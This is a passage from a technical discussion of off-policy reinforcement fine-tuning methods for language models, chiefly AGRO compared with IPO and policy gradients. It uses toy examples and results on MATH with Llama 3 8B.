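where ℓ is the log-ratio to the reference. This is the IPO gradient with a difference of rewards in place of a preference, up to scale. Subtracting the other response's value is essential here. It reduces noise when samples come from the current policy, but with older samples it also changes the average gradient. Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, likewise stress the choice of baseline in an earlier off-policy method without importance weights, which generalises both IPO and the classic policy gradient. They tested it on a toy bandit and on summarisation with a learned reward. *Trinity-RFT* (2025), which describes a framework for reinforcement fine-tuning, also reports that an ordinary policy gradient can give a usable direction on old samples if the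 baseline is the group's mean reward.

When samples come from an older policy, using a baseline for the reward alone does not ensure convergence to the optimal policy. In a tabular problem, Tang and colleagues kept μ equal to π_ref and compared AGRO with a policy gradient that used such a baseline and the exact gradient of KL(π_θ‖π_ref). AGRO converged to the optimal policy, but the policy gradient did not.

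The two-response example shows why. Suppose a earns 0.2 more reward than b, and the samples come from the uniform reference. The reward part of the policy gradient is always 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, however rarely the current policy would choose b. The KL gradient, before it is multiplied by β, is π(a)π(b)θ, which never exceeds 0.224. For any β below about 0.22, the penalty's gradient is therefore too small to cancel the reward part, and π(a) goes to 1. AGRO's gradient is proportional to 0.2 − βθ, so at β = 0.1 training stops at the correct value, π(a) = 0.88.

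The same reasoning explains the difference between Nash Mirror Prox and Nash Prox. In the example, with samples always drawn from the uniform reference, β = 0.1 and no target penalty, the unsquared surrogate would stop at π(a) = 0.83 because its penalties have no baseline, whereas the squared loss stops at 0.88.

### AGRO on MATH

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, with four responses per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On fresh samples, AGRO and the ordinary regularised policy gradient performed about equally, as expected from their matching gradients. Each gained about 4 points in test accuracy over the reference.

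They also tried differentiating through the sampling distribution, which gained 7 points. This is an average over two runs, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. They say that following this fuller gradient also leads to the optimal policy, but their theorem covers only where the loss is lowest, not whether training reaches that point. As noted for Online IPO, a policy can also reduce such a loss by always giving the same answer, even a bad one.

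In one test of AGRO on old samples, every response came from the reference model and the samples were never refreshed. Without regularisation, accuracy collapsed as training continued. With β = 0.01, AGRO reached a higher peak accuracy than a policy gradient with a token-level KL penalty, and it was more accurate at equal numbers of epochs. In a milder test that replaced half of the fresh samples with old ones from a buffer, the two methods did not differ significantly. The policy gradient had no importance weights in either test, so the results do not show whether AGRO is better than a policy gradient with them.

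The guarantee also requires μ to cover every response, but a finite dataset constrains only the responses in it. Tang and colleagues note that extreme off-policy training can still be unstable and suggest combining AGRO with importance sampling. They also warn that the gradient of the squared penalty grows in proportion to response length, so β should be smaller for longer responses.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that its off-policy method matches or outperforms GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation, with better sample efficiency.

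### Preferences that depend on the opponent

AGRO's theorem requires a reward that does not depend on the sampling policy μ. When a squared loss uses verdicts between two responses from μ, the reward is the probability of beating μ, so changing μ changes the reward. As with IPO on a fixed dataset, training stops at the best response to μ, which is generally not the equilibrium.

Sampling from an older policy can move the minimum of the loss far from the equilibrium. In the three-rater cycle with a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If the dataset comes from a policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and β = 0.1, the policy that minimises the squared loss has probabilities of about 0.29, 0.15 and 0.56, and more data from the same older policy would not correct this.

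The sampler can matter even when preferences are not cyclic. In the Bradley–Terry example with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, the win probability of y₂ exceeds that of y₃ by 0.23 against y₁ and by 0.32 against y₂ itself. The best-response probabilities therefore differ between the two opponents, although the ranking is the same. In the two-response example the gap is always 0.2, so the sampler had no effect on the result.

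Samples that lag by a fixed number of updates can prevent the policy from reaching the equilibrium. The equilibrium is still a possible stopping point, because if the policy settles, the older copy settles at the same place. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and exact gradient steps of size 1 on the payoff, each step with fresh samples multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by 0.971. With unweighted samples from one update earlier, the long-run factor is 0.981. With unweighted samples from five updates earlier, it is 1.008, so the policy spirals outwards. Weighting both responses restores 0.971 but adds variance.

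A squared loss can do without some of these weights if it compares the responses being adjusted, y and y', with a separate opponent, y″. If all three come from π_old, the verdicts involving y″ need the weight w(y″) so that they estimate win rates against the current policy. The weights on y and y' can be left out, as in AGRO, because they do not affect where training stops. If the program has stored verdicts between all the responses to a prompt, it can recompute the weights as the policy changes without calling the judge again.
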